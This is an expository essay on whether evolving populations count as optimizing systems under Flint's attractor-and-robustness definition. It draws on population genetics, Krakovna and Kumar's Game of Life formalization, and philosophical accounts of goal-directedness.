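# Evolution by natural selection under attractor and robustness definitions of optimization

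## Evolving populations and the language of attractors

Evolution by natural selection is the change in a population over generations that happens because some inherited variants leave more offspring than others. This process might count as optimization under some definitions, which call a system an optimizer if it moves from a wide range of starting states toward a small set of target states and keeps doing so when disturbed. Alex Flint defines an "optimizing system" in roughly this way. Asking whether populations qualify requires terms from biology, such as genes, fitness and selection, and from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change according to a rule.

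### How a population evolves

Darwin illustrated natural selection with wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. Their pups tend to have long legs too, so over many generations long legs become common. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced this argument to three requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals differ in their traits, those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in those traits. If pups did not resemble their parents, any increase in the share of long-legged wolves in one generation would disappear in the next.

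The resemblance comes mostly from genes. A gene can exist in several variants, called alleles, and an allele's frequency is its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. Biologists often define evolution as any change in these frequencies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006), four things can cause such a change: natural selection, mutation, genetic drift and migration.

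Selection works through fitness, the number of offspring that an individual of a given type can expect to leave in a given environment. Because this is an expected number, a very fit wolf may still drown young. Fitness also depends on the environment, so long legs may be worth little to a wolf where the prey is slow.

A small calculation shows how selection acts. Take bacteria, which reproduce by dividing and carry one copy of each gene. Suppose that carriers of a variant A leave 1.1 offspring for every one that the others leave, and write p for the frequency of A. In the next generation the frequency will be

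p′ = 1.1p / (1.1p + (1 − p)),

where the bottom line is the average fitness of the population. If A starts at 1%, it stands at 1.1% a generation later, which hardly looks like progress. But the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a tenth every generation. After 24 generations A has reached 9%, after 48 about half, after 72 about 91%, and after 96 about 99%. The curve is S-shaped: slow while A is rare, fastest when the two types are equally common, and slow again when few non-carriers remain to replace. Only the ratio of the two fitnesses counts, as LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* explains, so 2.2 offspring against 2 would give the same curve.

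Selection can only act on variants that already exist. New variants come from mutations, copying errors that affect roughly one in a million copies of a given gene each generation. Because mutation keeps producing harmful variants, selection rarely eliminates them. Animals and most plants carry two copies of each gene, and some variants harm only individuals that carry two copies of the variant. If mutation creates such a variant at a rate u, and the variant lowers those individuals' fitness by a fraction s, its frequency settles at the square root of u/s, where selection removes copies as fast as mutation adds them. If u is one in a million and s is 1%, that frequency is 1%.

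Genetic drift is the part chance plays in who reproduces. It is usually illustrated by a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn, an image that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces to the 1930s. If half the balls are red, the share of red in a draw of 20 will typically differ from the true share by about 11 percentage points, and in a draw of 2,000 by about one. If the urn is refilled in the proportions just drawn and the process is repeated, the share of red changes at random from round to round, and by more when the draws are small, until one colour is gone. Gene frequencies in small populations change in much the same way, even when no variant is better than another.

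Migration is the simplest of the four. Newcomers pull the frequencies in a population toward those of the place they came from.

### States, rules and basins

A dynamical system has a state, meaning the numbers that describe it at a given moment, and a rule that turns the current state into the next one. Its configuration space is the set of all states it could be in. In the bacteria example above, the state is p, the configuration space is the interval from 0 to 1, and the rule is the formula for p′.

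A ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them illustrates how such systems behave. The ball rolls downhill slowly, with so much friction that it never overshoots. The state of the system is the ball's position. Wherever the ball starts, it ends at the bottom of one valley or the other and stays there. Each valley floor is an attractor, a state (or set of states) that the system approaches from nearby and then does not leave. The starting positions from which the ball reaches a given floor make up that attractor's basin of attraction. The term comes from geography, and the Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* entry compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point.

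A ball balanced exactly on the ridge would also stay where it is, but the slightest touch would send it away for good, so the top of the ridge is an equilibrium but not an attractor. An attractor can also be a cycle, a loop of states that the system repeats, rather than a single point. For example, a clock's pendulum settles into the same regular swing after any large enough first push.

A perturbation is a disturbance from outside, such as a shove to the ball. The ball rolls back after a small shove, but a large one pushes it over the ridge into the other valley, where it stays after the shoving stops. Beisner et al. (2003), who use the ball to explain how ecological communities change, note that the valley's width limits how large a shove the ball can take and the steepness of its sides determines how fast the ball returns. A valley can be wide but have gently sloping sides. The ball can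 then withstand one large shove, but several small ones in quick succession may carry it out, because it has not recovered from one when the next arrives.

The observer partly chooses which disturbances to consider. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026), in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, give the example of a species missing from a community. Its absence is stable if no individuals can arrive, but unstable if a few can arrive and multiply. The same is true of a missing gene variant. Under the formula above, a bacterial population at p = 0 stays there forever, but a single mutation is enough to start A increasing, unless drift removes it first.

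### A population as a point

We can describe evolution in the language of attractors by treating the whole population as one ball. Its position is a list of gene frequencies, one for each variant being tracked, or of average traits, such as mean leg length and mean weight. Individual wolves are born and die, but only the population moves through this space.

In the bacterial example, the attractor is p = 1, where every cell carries A, and its basin is every frequency above zero. Populations that start at 1% and 60% both reach the attractor, though the one that starts at 60% reaches it sooner.

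When individuals carry two copies of each gene, they can have two copies of A, two of its rival B, or one of each. In the African butterfly *Pseudacraea eurytus*, individuals with two like copies of a certain gene resemble one or the other of two different butterfly species, and predators take fewer of them as a result. Those with mixed copies resemble neither and suffer heavy predation. LibreTexts gives a similar example with made-up fitnesses: 1.1 for AA, 1 for the mixed type and 1.2 for BB. It has two attractors, all A and all B, and the boundary between them is where A makes up two thirds of the copies. A population that starts with a higher share of A goes to all A, even though all B would give it a higher average fitness, because selection acts against B while B makes up less than a third of the copies.

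If the mixed type is the fittest, the result is the reverse. With fitnesses of 0.9 for AA, 1 for the mixed type and 0.85 for BB, the population moves to a mixture with 60% A, whether A starts at 1 copy in 1,000 or at 999. This interior point is the only attractor, and its basin is nearly the whole space.

However, processes other than selection can also produce an attractor in gene-frequency space. Suppose that no variant is fitter than any other, and that a tenth of the population in each generation consists of newcomers among whom A has a frequency of 30%. The gap between A's frequency in the population and 30% then shrinks by a tenth every generation, so 30% is an attractor whose basin includes every starting frequency.

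### Peaks, valleys and two meanings of convergence

In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, in which height represents the fitness of each genotype (an organism's full set of gene variants) or each value of a trait. Good states are peaks, and populations under selection climb. Physicists and people who study dynamical systems instead picture a ball that rolls downhill and settles in a valley. Sherrington (1996), in *Landscape Paradigms in Physics and Biology*, notes that the two pictures are the same thing upside down. A "fitness valley" is therefore a place that populations under selection leave, and the basin of a fitness peak consists of the slopes that lead up to it.

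A second difference is what each location in the landscape represents. In the butterfly example, each location was a whole population with a certain mixture of variants, and the height was average fitness. In much recent work, each location is a single genotype, and its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away. If mutations are rare and selection is strong, nearly all members of a population share a genotype at any given time, so the population sits at one location and occasionally moves to a fitter neighbour. It stops at a peak, where no single mutation increases fitness, though the peak may be a low one. Wright already worried about populations getting stuck in this way.

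*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of basin on such a map. The gradient basin of a peak contains the genotypes that reach it if every step goes to the fittest neighbour available. Its adaptive basin contains every genotype from which at least one uphill path leads there. Adaptive basins, unlike gradient basins, can overlap, and a population in the overlap may end on either peak, depending on which beneficial mutation happens to come first. The starting point of the ball in the two valleys determined where it would end, but for a population in an overlap, one can give only the probability of reaching each peak.

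Some systems have no landscape. A landscape in the strict sense requires a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that only rises or only falls as the system changes. No quantity can keep rising or keep falling around a cycle, because it must return to its old value when the system does. In simple models of one gene, average fitness is a Lyapunov function as long as the fitness of each genotype is fixed. But fitness often varies. For example, a colour pattern may protect its bearers only while it is rare, so the landscape changes as the pattern becomes more or less common.

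"Convergence" also means different things to the two groups. In a dynamical system, trajectories converge when they approach the same attractor. In biology, convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. Marine sticklebacks, small fish with bony armour plates, colonized many freshwater lakes after the last ice age, and the lake populations repeatedly lost the plates. Several human populations with a history of keeping cattle evolved the ability to digest milk as adults, through different mutations. Populations in cases like these may also be approaching the same attractor, but whether they arrive at the same place depends on the choice of space. The milk-drinking populations reached the same place in a space of traits but different places in a space of mutations.

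### Disturbing the state and disturbing the rules

A storm that kills half a population is like a shove that moves a ball without changing the ground beneath it. A lasting change in the climate alters the fitness of every type, which is like reshaping the ground while leaving the ball in place.

In the butterfly example, suppose a group of migrants that are all B joins a population that is all A, and no more migrants follow. If the migrants make up 20% of the enlarged population, A starts at 80%, above the ridge at two thirds, and climbs back to 100%. If they make up 40%, A starts at 60% and keeps falling until it is gone, long after the migration has ended. By contrast, killing half of a large population at random hardly changes the frequency of A, so the ball barely moves in this space. It would move a long way in a space that also included the number of individuals.

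Suppose instead that the climate changes and the fitness of the mixed type rises from 1 to 1.15. Each additional copy of B is then an advantage, and the valley around all A no longer exists. The population stays at all A until mutation or migration supplies enough copies of B that chance does not remove them, and then it moves toward all B. If the old climate returns while the frequency of A is still above two thirds, A recovers. If it returns later, the population continues to all B, so a temporary change in fitness can permanently change the population's composition.

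Ecologists call a disturbance a pulse if it passes and leaves conditions as they were, and a press if it shifts conditions and keeps them shifted. The line between a system's state and its rules sometimes depends on how we choose to model it. In a fishery discussed by Beisner et al., fishing belongs to the rules if the fleet's catch rate does not depend on the number of fish. If the fleet responds quickly to the size of the stock, it is better to count fishing as part of the state of a larger system of boats and fish. Predators, parasites and competitors raise the same problem for an evolving population, because they evolve in response to it. Anyone who claims that a population is robust therefore has to specify what belongs to its state and what belongs to its surroundings.

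In the one-gene examples, we can find the attractors and their basins by hand. Real populations are finite, have thousands of genes and live in changing environments, and it is far from obvious which of their features, if any, would stay stable long enough to serve as a target. This leaves open whether evolving populations have a basin of attraction and, if they do, what attractor it surrounds.

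## Definitions of optimization that rest on robustness

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization by how physical systems behave over time, so that one definition covers both a program optimizing a number and an engineer optimizing a factory. An optimizing system tends toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and still tends toward that set after a disturbance. The definition requires neither intention nor a target that is good for anyone.

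Flint's definition also applies only to whole systems. A building site and its builders together count as an optimizing system, because the builders will put back a wall that someone removes overnight. Flint does not ask which part of the site is "the optimizer", since the optimization involves the whole system, just as an orbit involves both a planet and its star.

### Systems that pass and systems that fail

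Flint's opening example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves x a small step down the slope of the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. Each step replaces x with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

From a guess of 1, the program slowly rises to 1.41421…, and near the end each step removes 1.6% of the remaining error. If someone overwrites x with 10 during the run, x then falls to 6.08, then 5.23, and eventually reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a central variable halfway through.

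The basin for this code is smaller than the one Flint gives, which is every number the computer can store. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of 2. A guess of 0 never moves, because the slope is zero. A guess of 100 overshoots to about −3,900, and the numbers then grow until the program fails. It is easy to miss these exceptions after a few successful runs, but they can be worked out from the formula.

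A tree also meets the definition. Flint imagines a sealed region 100 metres on each side, containing soil, air and one tree. The configuration space is every possible arrangement of the atoms in that region. The target set is the arrangements that include a full-grown tree, and the basin is the arrangements that include a viable tree, even one that is still a seed. The definition allows a disturbance, such as sawing off a branch, to change which full-grown tree results, as long as the system still reaches the target set. Many trees will even grow a new trunk from the stump. Flint adds that natural selection may explain why such trees exist but does not drive the growth of this one. Flint does not test whether an evolving population would meet the definition.

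Moving billiard balls do not meet the definition. They eventually come to rest, but shifting one ball a few centimetres while they are rolling changes where they stop, so no particular arrangement attracts them. A satellite does not meet the definition either. A small push has no chaotic effect on it, but puts it into a slightly different orbit, where it stays. Flint later contradicts this verdict by listing the satellite as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in the form of a loop. The earlier verdict is better, since an orbit in empty space does not draw in nearby states.

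The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan, who used it against definitions that call something an optimizer whenever it keeps matter in a small set of states. A capped bottle keeps its water inside, and far fewer arrangements have all the water in the bottle than have it anywhere in the room. But the water was inside to begin with. If someone puts one molecule outside the bottle, nothing brings it back, so the basin is no larger than the target set, and the cap does not meet a definition that requires a larger basin. A cap that let molecules in but not out would meet it, because the water vapour in a sealed room would slowly collect in the bottle.

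Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed measuring optimization by the improbability of the outcome. By this measure, a process has optimized strongly if its result ranks high in an agent's preferences and would rarely arise by chance. Flint's test does not use preferences, and it depends on what the system does after a disturbance rather than how unlikely the end state was.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

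Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and proposes three measures of it, including robustness. Robustness is the number of dimensions along which one can disturb a system without changing its tendency toward the target set, together with the size of the disturbance it can absorb along each. A ball in a valley tolerates changes in its position and speed, but it will stop if we put a barrier across the slope or carve the ball into a cube. If we add a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can cope with barriers too, but a single flipped bit in the robot's memory may then disable the robot.

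Duality is the extent to which the part of a system that does the optimizing can be separated from the part that undergoes it. The robot and the ball separate cleanly, but a tree has no such division. Its DNA can't be singled out as the optimizer, because DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and the cell needs water and energy that the rest of the tree collects.

Retargetability is how easily a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. Reversing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley. No microscopic change will make a ball without a robot roll to a new destination. Flint places the tree in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once.

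### A formal version in the Game of Life

None of these measures has a formula. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) made robustness and retargetability more precise in a toy universe, John Conway's Game of Life. It consists of an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

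Krakovna and Kumar take a pattern p, which is some finite arrangement of live cells, and a context c, which is a state of the whole grid. To place p in c, they fill a patch of the grid with p and its border and leave the rest as it is in c. They write the resulting board as c(p). A property P is a set of boards, and it serves as the target. The definition of robustness is then:

p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the board c(p) reaches P after some number of steps.

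A glider is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. An eater is a small pattern that destroys a glider arriving on the right path and then regains its shape. For example, let C contain the contexts in which a glider is approaching on that path and the rest of the grid is empty. Every board then ends with the eater alone, so the eater is robust for that outcome within C. Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to Flint's ball in a valley. They compare the glider to the satellite, because a glider redirected by a collision does not return to its old course. The bottle cap corresponds to a block, a motionless square of four live cells that stray cells beside it can easily destroy.

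If we hold p and P fixed, the basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts C in which p always reaches P. If we hold p and C fixed, the minimal property is the smallest set of boards P that p reaches from every context in C. For example, if a glider may start at any of 1,000 distances from an eater, the boards all converge to the one with only the eater on it, so the minimal property contains a single board. If a block instead sits among other motionless patterns in any of 1,000 layouts, none of which disturbs it, nothing ever changes and the boards do not converge. The minimal property then contains 1,000 boards, one for each starting layout.

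Reaching P is a weak requirement, since a board could pass through P and leave again. Krakovna and Kumar also define a stronger requirement, that the board must stay in P from some step on, which is closer to the usual meaning of an attractor.

This scheme treats disturbances as part of the context. For example, a glider that will hit the pattern after 500 steps is already on the board at the start. The scheme therefore does not distinguish a disturbance along the way from a different starting state. It does not cover an experimenter who changes cells partway through.

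Retargetability builds on the same definition. A pattern is retargetable for a list of goals if, for each goal, a small change makes the pattern robust for that goal within some shared set of contexts. Rotating a glider gun, which emits a stream of gliders, can send them into any quarter of the grid. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer can produce different outputs. But a context that changes the input will also change the output, so the features that make the computer easy to retarget also make it less robust. Krakovna and Kumar suspect there may be a general trade-off but leave the question open.

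### Persistence, plasticity and fields

Long before Flint, Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel used a similar criterion to explain how a physical thing could be goal-directed. They identified two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is returning to a path toward a goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is finding such a path from many starting points. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship has both, because it corrects its course when a current pushes it aside and can reach the ship from many launch points.

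Nagel noticed that a ball released at the lip of a bowl would also qualify, and he did not want to call it goal-directed. He therefore also required persistence and plasticity to come from an independent mechanism, complex enough that its action could not be attributed simply to natural laws. His example was the governor that regulates an engine's speed. The biologist Daniel McShea keeps persistence and plasticity as criteria but drops this condition, because a governor obeys natural laws as much as a ball does and there seems to be no principled way to separate the two cases.

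McShea's own account, field theory, concerns where the guidance comes from. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that a goal-directed thing moves or changes inside a larger physical structure, a field, that directs it. For example, a sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched follows the Earth's magnetic field. The turtle can start from many places and recover from many detours because the field is present wherever the currents carry it. The turtle's brain is necessary, but only the field carries information about where the beach lies. A field can also be a chemical gradient in an embryo, or the sloping bank of a lake that directs rainwater down to the shore. One billiard ball striking another is not a field, because it acts at a single place. A field must also stay stable for a long time compared with the movements it guides. McShea counts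 natural selection as goal-directed in this sense, with a lineage's ecological surroundings as the field.

Field theory is also relevant to retargetability. Babcock and McShea describe experiments by the biologist Michael Levin, who altered the electrical state of flatworms after cutting off their heads and tails. The worms grew back with a head at each end, and when he cut them again, they regrew both heads. In Flint's terms, the experiment gave the worms a new target set without changing their genes. Flint thought that doing the same to a tree would require changing the DNA in every cell.

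Plasticity corresponds closely to the width of a basin, and persistence to robustness, though robustness in Flint's sense also covers disturbances to the working parts, such as cutting a wire in the robot. Persistence does not require a return to the original path. After someone overwrites the guess in the square-root program, the program passes through different numbers, but it is persistent because they lead to the same answer.

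In 2022, Francis Heylighen explicitly described a goal as an attractor. He meant attractors far from equilibrium, which a system can hold only while energy flows through it, as a mammal holds its body temperature. The system compensates for any disturbance that leaves it inside the attractor's basin, but it may fail if a disturbance takes it outside. A ball at the bottom of a bowl needs no energy to stay there, so this account excludes it without Nagel's condition. Barandiaran and Rama give a stricter account in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*. They treat goals as temporary attractors in an organism's sensing and moving, and require the organism to start an action in relation to the goal and then adapt it when something interferes.

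### Objections and replies

In Flint's definition, the requirement that the tendency continue "despite perturbations" may add nothing to the requirement that there be a basin. A reviewer commenting on *The ground of optimization* pointed out that if every state in the basin leads to the target set, a disturbance that leaves the system in the basin cannot prevent it from getting there. By the same reasoning, persistence follows from plasticity, because a disturbed system is a system with a new starting point.

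The reviewer is right about closed systems with fixed rules and only an occasional disturbance. But when disturbances keep coming, the speed of recovery matters as well as the width of the basin, as it did when several quick shoves pushed the ball out of a wide valley. And if a disturbance changes the rules, the old basin no longer determines where the system will go. Enlarging the system, as with the boats and the fish, would restore fixed rules, but we would then have to find the basin of the enlarged system. When that is impractical, robustness is worth measuring separately.

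The word "small" is harder to interpret, because nobody has settled how small a target set must be or how to measure its size. The universe as a whole is a clear case. Flint says it is not an optimizing system, or at most an extremely weak one, because nearly all possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set would fill almost the entire basin. Krakovna and Kumar consider counting boards, counting live cells and taking the length of the shortest description, but commit to none of them. They at first classed the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few stray live cells on it soon die out. They withdrew the example when they realized that stray cells also die out in the empty areas around any finite pattern, so every such pattern would qualify.

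A natural measure is the size of the basin divided by the size of the target set. If 1,024 possible starting states all lead to one final state, the ratio is 1,024, or ten halvings. In a continuous space, however, a single point has zero size, so every single-point attractor gets an infinite score unless we decide how close counts as arriving. The score also depends on which quantity we measure. Among circles with a radius of up to 10 cm, those under 1 cm make up a tenth of the range if we measure by radius and a hundredth if we measure by area.

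Worse, one can inflate any basin by adding irrelevant dimensions. A program that sets a variable to 0 takes 256 starting states to one if the variable has 8 bits, and about 18 quintillion to one if it has 64, though the task is no harder. Similarly, describing a ball in a valley with a thousand extra variables that all drop to zero after the first moment would enlarge the basin enormously without changing the size of the target set. Flint insists on describing systems by their physical configurations, which rules out invented variables but not a real 64-bit memory cell. Using the simplest description that captures the system's behaviour would narrow the choice, but people will disagree about which description is simplest. Comparisons between systems that share a configuration space are safer than absolute scores, because dimensions that both systems reset to zero multiply both ratios by the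 same amount and leave their order unchanged.

People who otherwise agree disagree about Nagel's ball in a bowl. Flint places it at the weak end of a continuous scale, and Babcock and McShea call it minimally goal-directed because it is so simple. Dovetail, a research group looking for a formal definition of optimization, also accepts in *Defining optimization* that attractors represent optimizers, but it is mostly interested in agents. The reviewer of Flint's essay thinks learning is what is missing. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas a ball reaches the bottom only where the ground happens to slope that way.

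A definition that counts the ball as an optimizing system is easy to satisfy. In the earlier example, where newcomers pulled a gene variant's frequency toward 30%, the population meets the definition without any selection. Finding an attractor in an evolving population would therefore be a modest result by itself. The target, the width of its basin, and whether selection moves the population there matter more.

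One could also name any outcome as the target once it has happened, such as whatever arrangement the billiard balls stop in. Dovetail compares this to the claim that any series of choices maximizes some utility function, and does not consider it a serious threat, though a good definition has to explain what is wrong with it. Robustness provides much of the explanation. If that arrangement had been the target, the balls would still have reached it after someone moved one of them, but they stop in a different arrangement.

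But vaguer targets pass this test. If the target is "all the balls at rest", a table with friction reaches it from any opening shot, however often someone interferes, as long as the interference eventually stops. Flint's verdict on billiards holds only for targets that specify where the balls lie. The satellite's failure also depends on the target, since air drag eventually brings a satellite in low orbit to the ground from many different starting orbits. In the Game of Life, one can always choose P to be the set of all starting boards that contain the pattern, so that each of those boards is in P at step zero. A target therefore has to be specific enough to exclude most of the basin, and someone has to name it before seeing the result.

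Some of Flint's readers would replace the target set with a ranking of states, so that a system optimizes if it keeps moving up the ranking. This would cover a traveller who always wants to go faster and so has no final state to reach. Flint worries that almost any behaviour would fit some ranking unless the ranking's complexity is limited.

### Why only part of a system can converge

Flint's definition applies to physically closed systems, and this conflicts with the reversibility of the fundamental laws of physics. A complete description of a closed system at one moment determines its past as well as its future, so two different complete states can never turn into the same state. If a closed system could start in any of a million exact states, it has a million possible exact states an hour later. In December 2025 Daniel C, who works with Aram Ebtekar on the thermodynamics of computation,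 concluded from this that only a subsystem can converge, and that the rest of the world must take up the information the subsystem loses.

For example, suppose a world consists of two switches, each set to 0 or 1, and the rule swaps their settings. If the second switch starts at 0, the first ends at 0 whatever its setting was, so it has converged. But the second switch now holds the first one's old setting, so the pair still has as many possible states as before.

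Daniel C distinguishes three ways an agent can bring a subsystem to a target under this constraint. In one, the second switch stands for the surroundings, and the lost information leaves as waste heat. In another, it stands for the agent's own memory. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that opens and shuts a tiny door to collect all the molecules of a gas on one side of a box, is an example of this. The gas ends up in a narrow range of states, but the demon has to keep a record of which side each molecule came from.

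The remaining way requires the agent to know something about the subsystem beforehand. Suppose the first switch belongs to the agent and already matches the second, so both are 0 or both are 1. The rule "flip the second switch if the first is 1" then always leaves the second at 0. The first switch doesn't change, and no new record is needed because the agent already had a copy of the second switch's original state.

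Algorithmic thermodynamics, the theory behind this work, measures the disorder of a single state by the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it. Under this theory, a demon can compress a record that contains regularities, which frees memory for more sorting. The amount of memory it can free depends on the record, not on what an observer believes about it.

Flint's examples still fit the definition if we apply it only to chosen variables. A ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley because friction turns its energy into heat. Its position converges, but the complete state of ball and ground does not, because the motions of the atoms in the ground differ slightly depending on where the ball started. Flint also acknowledges that every such system eventually runs down, and suggests assuming an outside source of power or judging the system only up to a set time. Evolving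 bacteria need one of these assumptions because they stop growing when their food runs out. They also need the restriction to chosen variables. Once every member of a population carries a variant, its gene frequency is the same whether 1% or 60% carried it at the start. The information about the starting point has passed into dead cells, waste products and heat, which a description in terms of gene frequencies leaves out.

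## What an evolving population could be converging on

Whether evolving populations count as optimizing systems depends on which configuration space and target set we choose. For example, sticklebacks from the sea might colonize ten lakes and lose most of their armour plates in every one. If the target is a low number of plates, all ten populations have reached it. If the target is a particular mutation, perhaps seven have, and if it is an exact genome sequence, none has. There are at least five candidates for the target.

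| Target | Basin | Is the target smaller than the basin? | Perturbations that count | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular genotype or body form | Genotypes or forms from which populations reach it | Yes, vastly | Mutations, migrants, a different ancestor | Populations in the same conditions settle on different genotypes or forms |
| A trait suited to the local environment | Trait values from which populations reach it | Yes, if someone specifies the range beforehand | Anything that shifts the trait while the environment stays the same | Populations outside the range stay there or move further away |
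| High mean fitness | Gene frequencies from which populations climb to a peak | Yes | Shifts in gene frequencies and, in a stricter version, new mutations | Selection alone lowers mean fitness, or a population settles away from any peak |
| A stable community of species | Communities that settle down | Only clearly so if the species and their numbers are part of the target | Loss or arrival of species, changes in climate | Types and numbers keep changing, or settle somewhere else after a disturbance |
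| The continued existence of life | Living planets on which life will last | No | Anything that kills organisms | Life dies out after a disturbance it was supposed to survive |

### A particular genotype or body form

A single genotype is about the smallest target an evolving population could converge on. A gene 1,000 DNA letters long has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 603 digits.

A small target can be easy to reach. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) describes an imaginary lock, based on an example by the biologist Richard Dawkins, with 23 wheels that each show one of 26 letters. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second will need about 10²⁵ years to get a given phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the phrase appears in about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to be set one after another. With wheels that stay put, the lock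 is an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because it reaches the same setting from any of the 26²³ possible settings, even if someone scrambles the wheels halfway through.

But this lock works only because something compares each letter with a phrase chosen in advance, and Arthur points out that evolution does not search for such a target. A population would behave like the lock only if every step toward one genotype raised fitness regardless of the rest of the genotype, but a step's effect usually depends on the rest. Changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time takes four steps if any string of letters is allowed. Arthur's route uses only real words, which stand for viable offspring, and takes five steps (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL). Some words have no such route to TAIL and therefore lie outside its basin.

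Many genotypes are also equally good. The genetic code has an average of about three codons for each of the 20 amino acids. With three codons each, a protein of 100 amino acids has 3¹⁰⁰ possible DNA sequences, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. These sequences differ little in fitness, so populations that all evolve the same protein will probably have different genotypes. The same problem applies to body forms, but less severely. Several lineages might evolve intelligence without evolving the brain of an octopus.

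### A trait suited to the local environment

A trait such as wing length leaves out most of this irrelevant detail. McShea gives the example of the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar that reached the island of Aldabra more than 130,000 years ago. There were probably no predators there, and the rails became flightless. The sea later covered the island and wiped them out. After the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar settled it again, and their descendants also became flightless.

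McShea takes this as a case of plasticity, because the lineage reached the same result from starting points separated in time. But both colonizations began with the same species, so the starting populations had similar traits. Two such colonizations can show that the evolutionary path is repeatable, but not how wide a range of starting traits leads to the same result. Evidence from birds that arrived with very different wings, or from a flightless population after an influx of flying migrants, would be more informative.

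An evolving population's target depends on its environment. If predators reached Aldabra, flight might become advantageous again, and the rails would have a new target without any change in how selection works. The population is therefore retargetable, though usually by larger changes than the microscopic ones Flint had in mind.

Other species are part of the environment too. The colour vision of bees and the colours of the flowers they visit suit each other. The neuroscientist Romain Brette concludes that optimization is a weak metaphor for this, because the criterion changes during the process. One could reply, as with the boats and the fish, that the system should include both bees and flowers, so that the target is a matched pair of eye and flower. But there may be many matched pairs, and nothing guarantees that bees and flowers will settle on any of them.

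### Why "whatever is fit here" is not a target

Defining the target as "whatever is fit here" to avoid these difficulties may make the target trivial. If biologists define fitness by how many offspring organisms leave, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. A population would reach that target whatever happened to it.

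The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* discusses two ways to avoid a circular definition of fitness. One, suggested by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, is to call an organism fitter if its traits better solve the "design problems" its environment poses. But nobody has a list of these problems, and if they all amount to leaving more descendants, the definition is circular again.

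The more popular answer treats fitness as a propensity to have many offspring, not as the number an organism actually has, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. It is difficult to find a formula for this propensity. Suppose one organism and its descendants each have two offspring every year, while another and its descendants each have one in odd years and three in even years, and parents die after reproducing. Both average two, but after ten years the first has 1,024 living descendants and the second has 243. The average therefore needs a correction for how much the number of offspring varies. Other cases need other corrections, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list of corrections is probably endless.

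A biologist can make and test a claim about a basin without a general formula. They can use the food, predators and physics of a place to predict the range of trait values that should win there, then check whether populations that start outside that range move into it. The claim that birds lose flight on islands without predators could be false, unlike the claim that they become whatever is fit. Brette makes the related objection that survival or reproduction, as a criterion, applies equally to every species, so it can't explain why some have brains and others don't.

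### An organ near a physical limit

The physicist William Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, asks anyone who calls a biological system optimal to say what "best" means and which alternatives were possible. One of Bialek's examples is the insect eye, which has many small lenses on a roughly spherical head. A lens of width d on a head of radius R covers an angle of about d/R, so smaller lenses give a finer image. But light spreads out when it passes through a small opening, which blurs the image by an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength of the light. The best compromise is where the two angles are about equal:

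d ≈ √(λR).

For a wavelength of 0.0005 mm and a head radius of 1 mm, d is about 0.022 mm. On a head four times as wide, the lenses should be twice as wide. The physiologist Horace Barlow tested this on museum specimens and found that lens width grows with the square root of head size across many species. The rule should fail for insects that fly in dim light, because they need larger lenses to collect enough of it. Bialek reports that this is roughly what happens.

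Predicting the width of these lenses did not require counting offspring, so the target is not circular. But an organ near a physical limit is not yet evidence of a basin. Barlow measured where insect lineages are now, and occupying a small set of states is not enough to show a basin, since water in a capped bottle does that too. Showing a basin would require finding lineages whose lenses were too large or too small and seeing them move toward the predicted width. The range of species helps a little, because heads grew and shrank as insects diversified and lens width seems to have changed with them. However, a growth pattern that ties lens width to head size could produce the same curve without selection correcting anything.

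Conversely, a population can have a broad basin around a poor design, as the one in the earlier two-copy example did around all A.

The human eye raises a different problem, because its receptors form no regular grid. Bialek and colleagues calculated how much information 1,141 receptors would capture in a regular grid and in a random layout. The grid was best, but over a wide range of conditions the random layout was only a few percent worse. If the target set includes every layout within a few percent of the best, it includes nearly all layouts, and there is hardly any basin outside it. Bialek makes the same point about prediction when he argues that if random mechanisms already do well at a task, the principle that organisms maximize their performance at it predicts very little.

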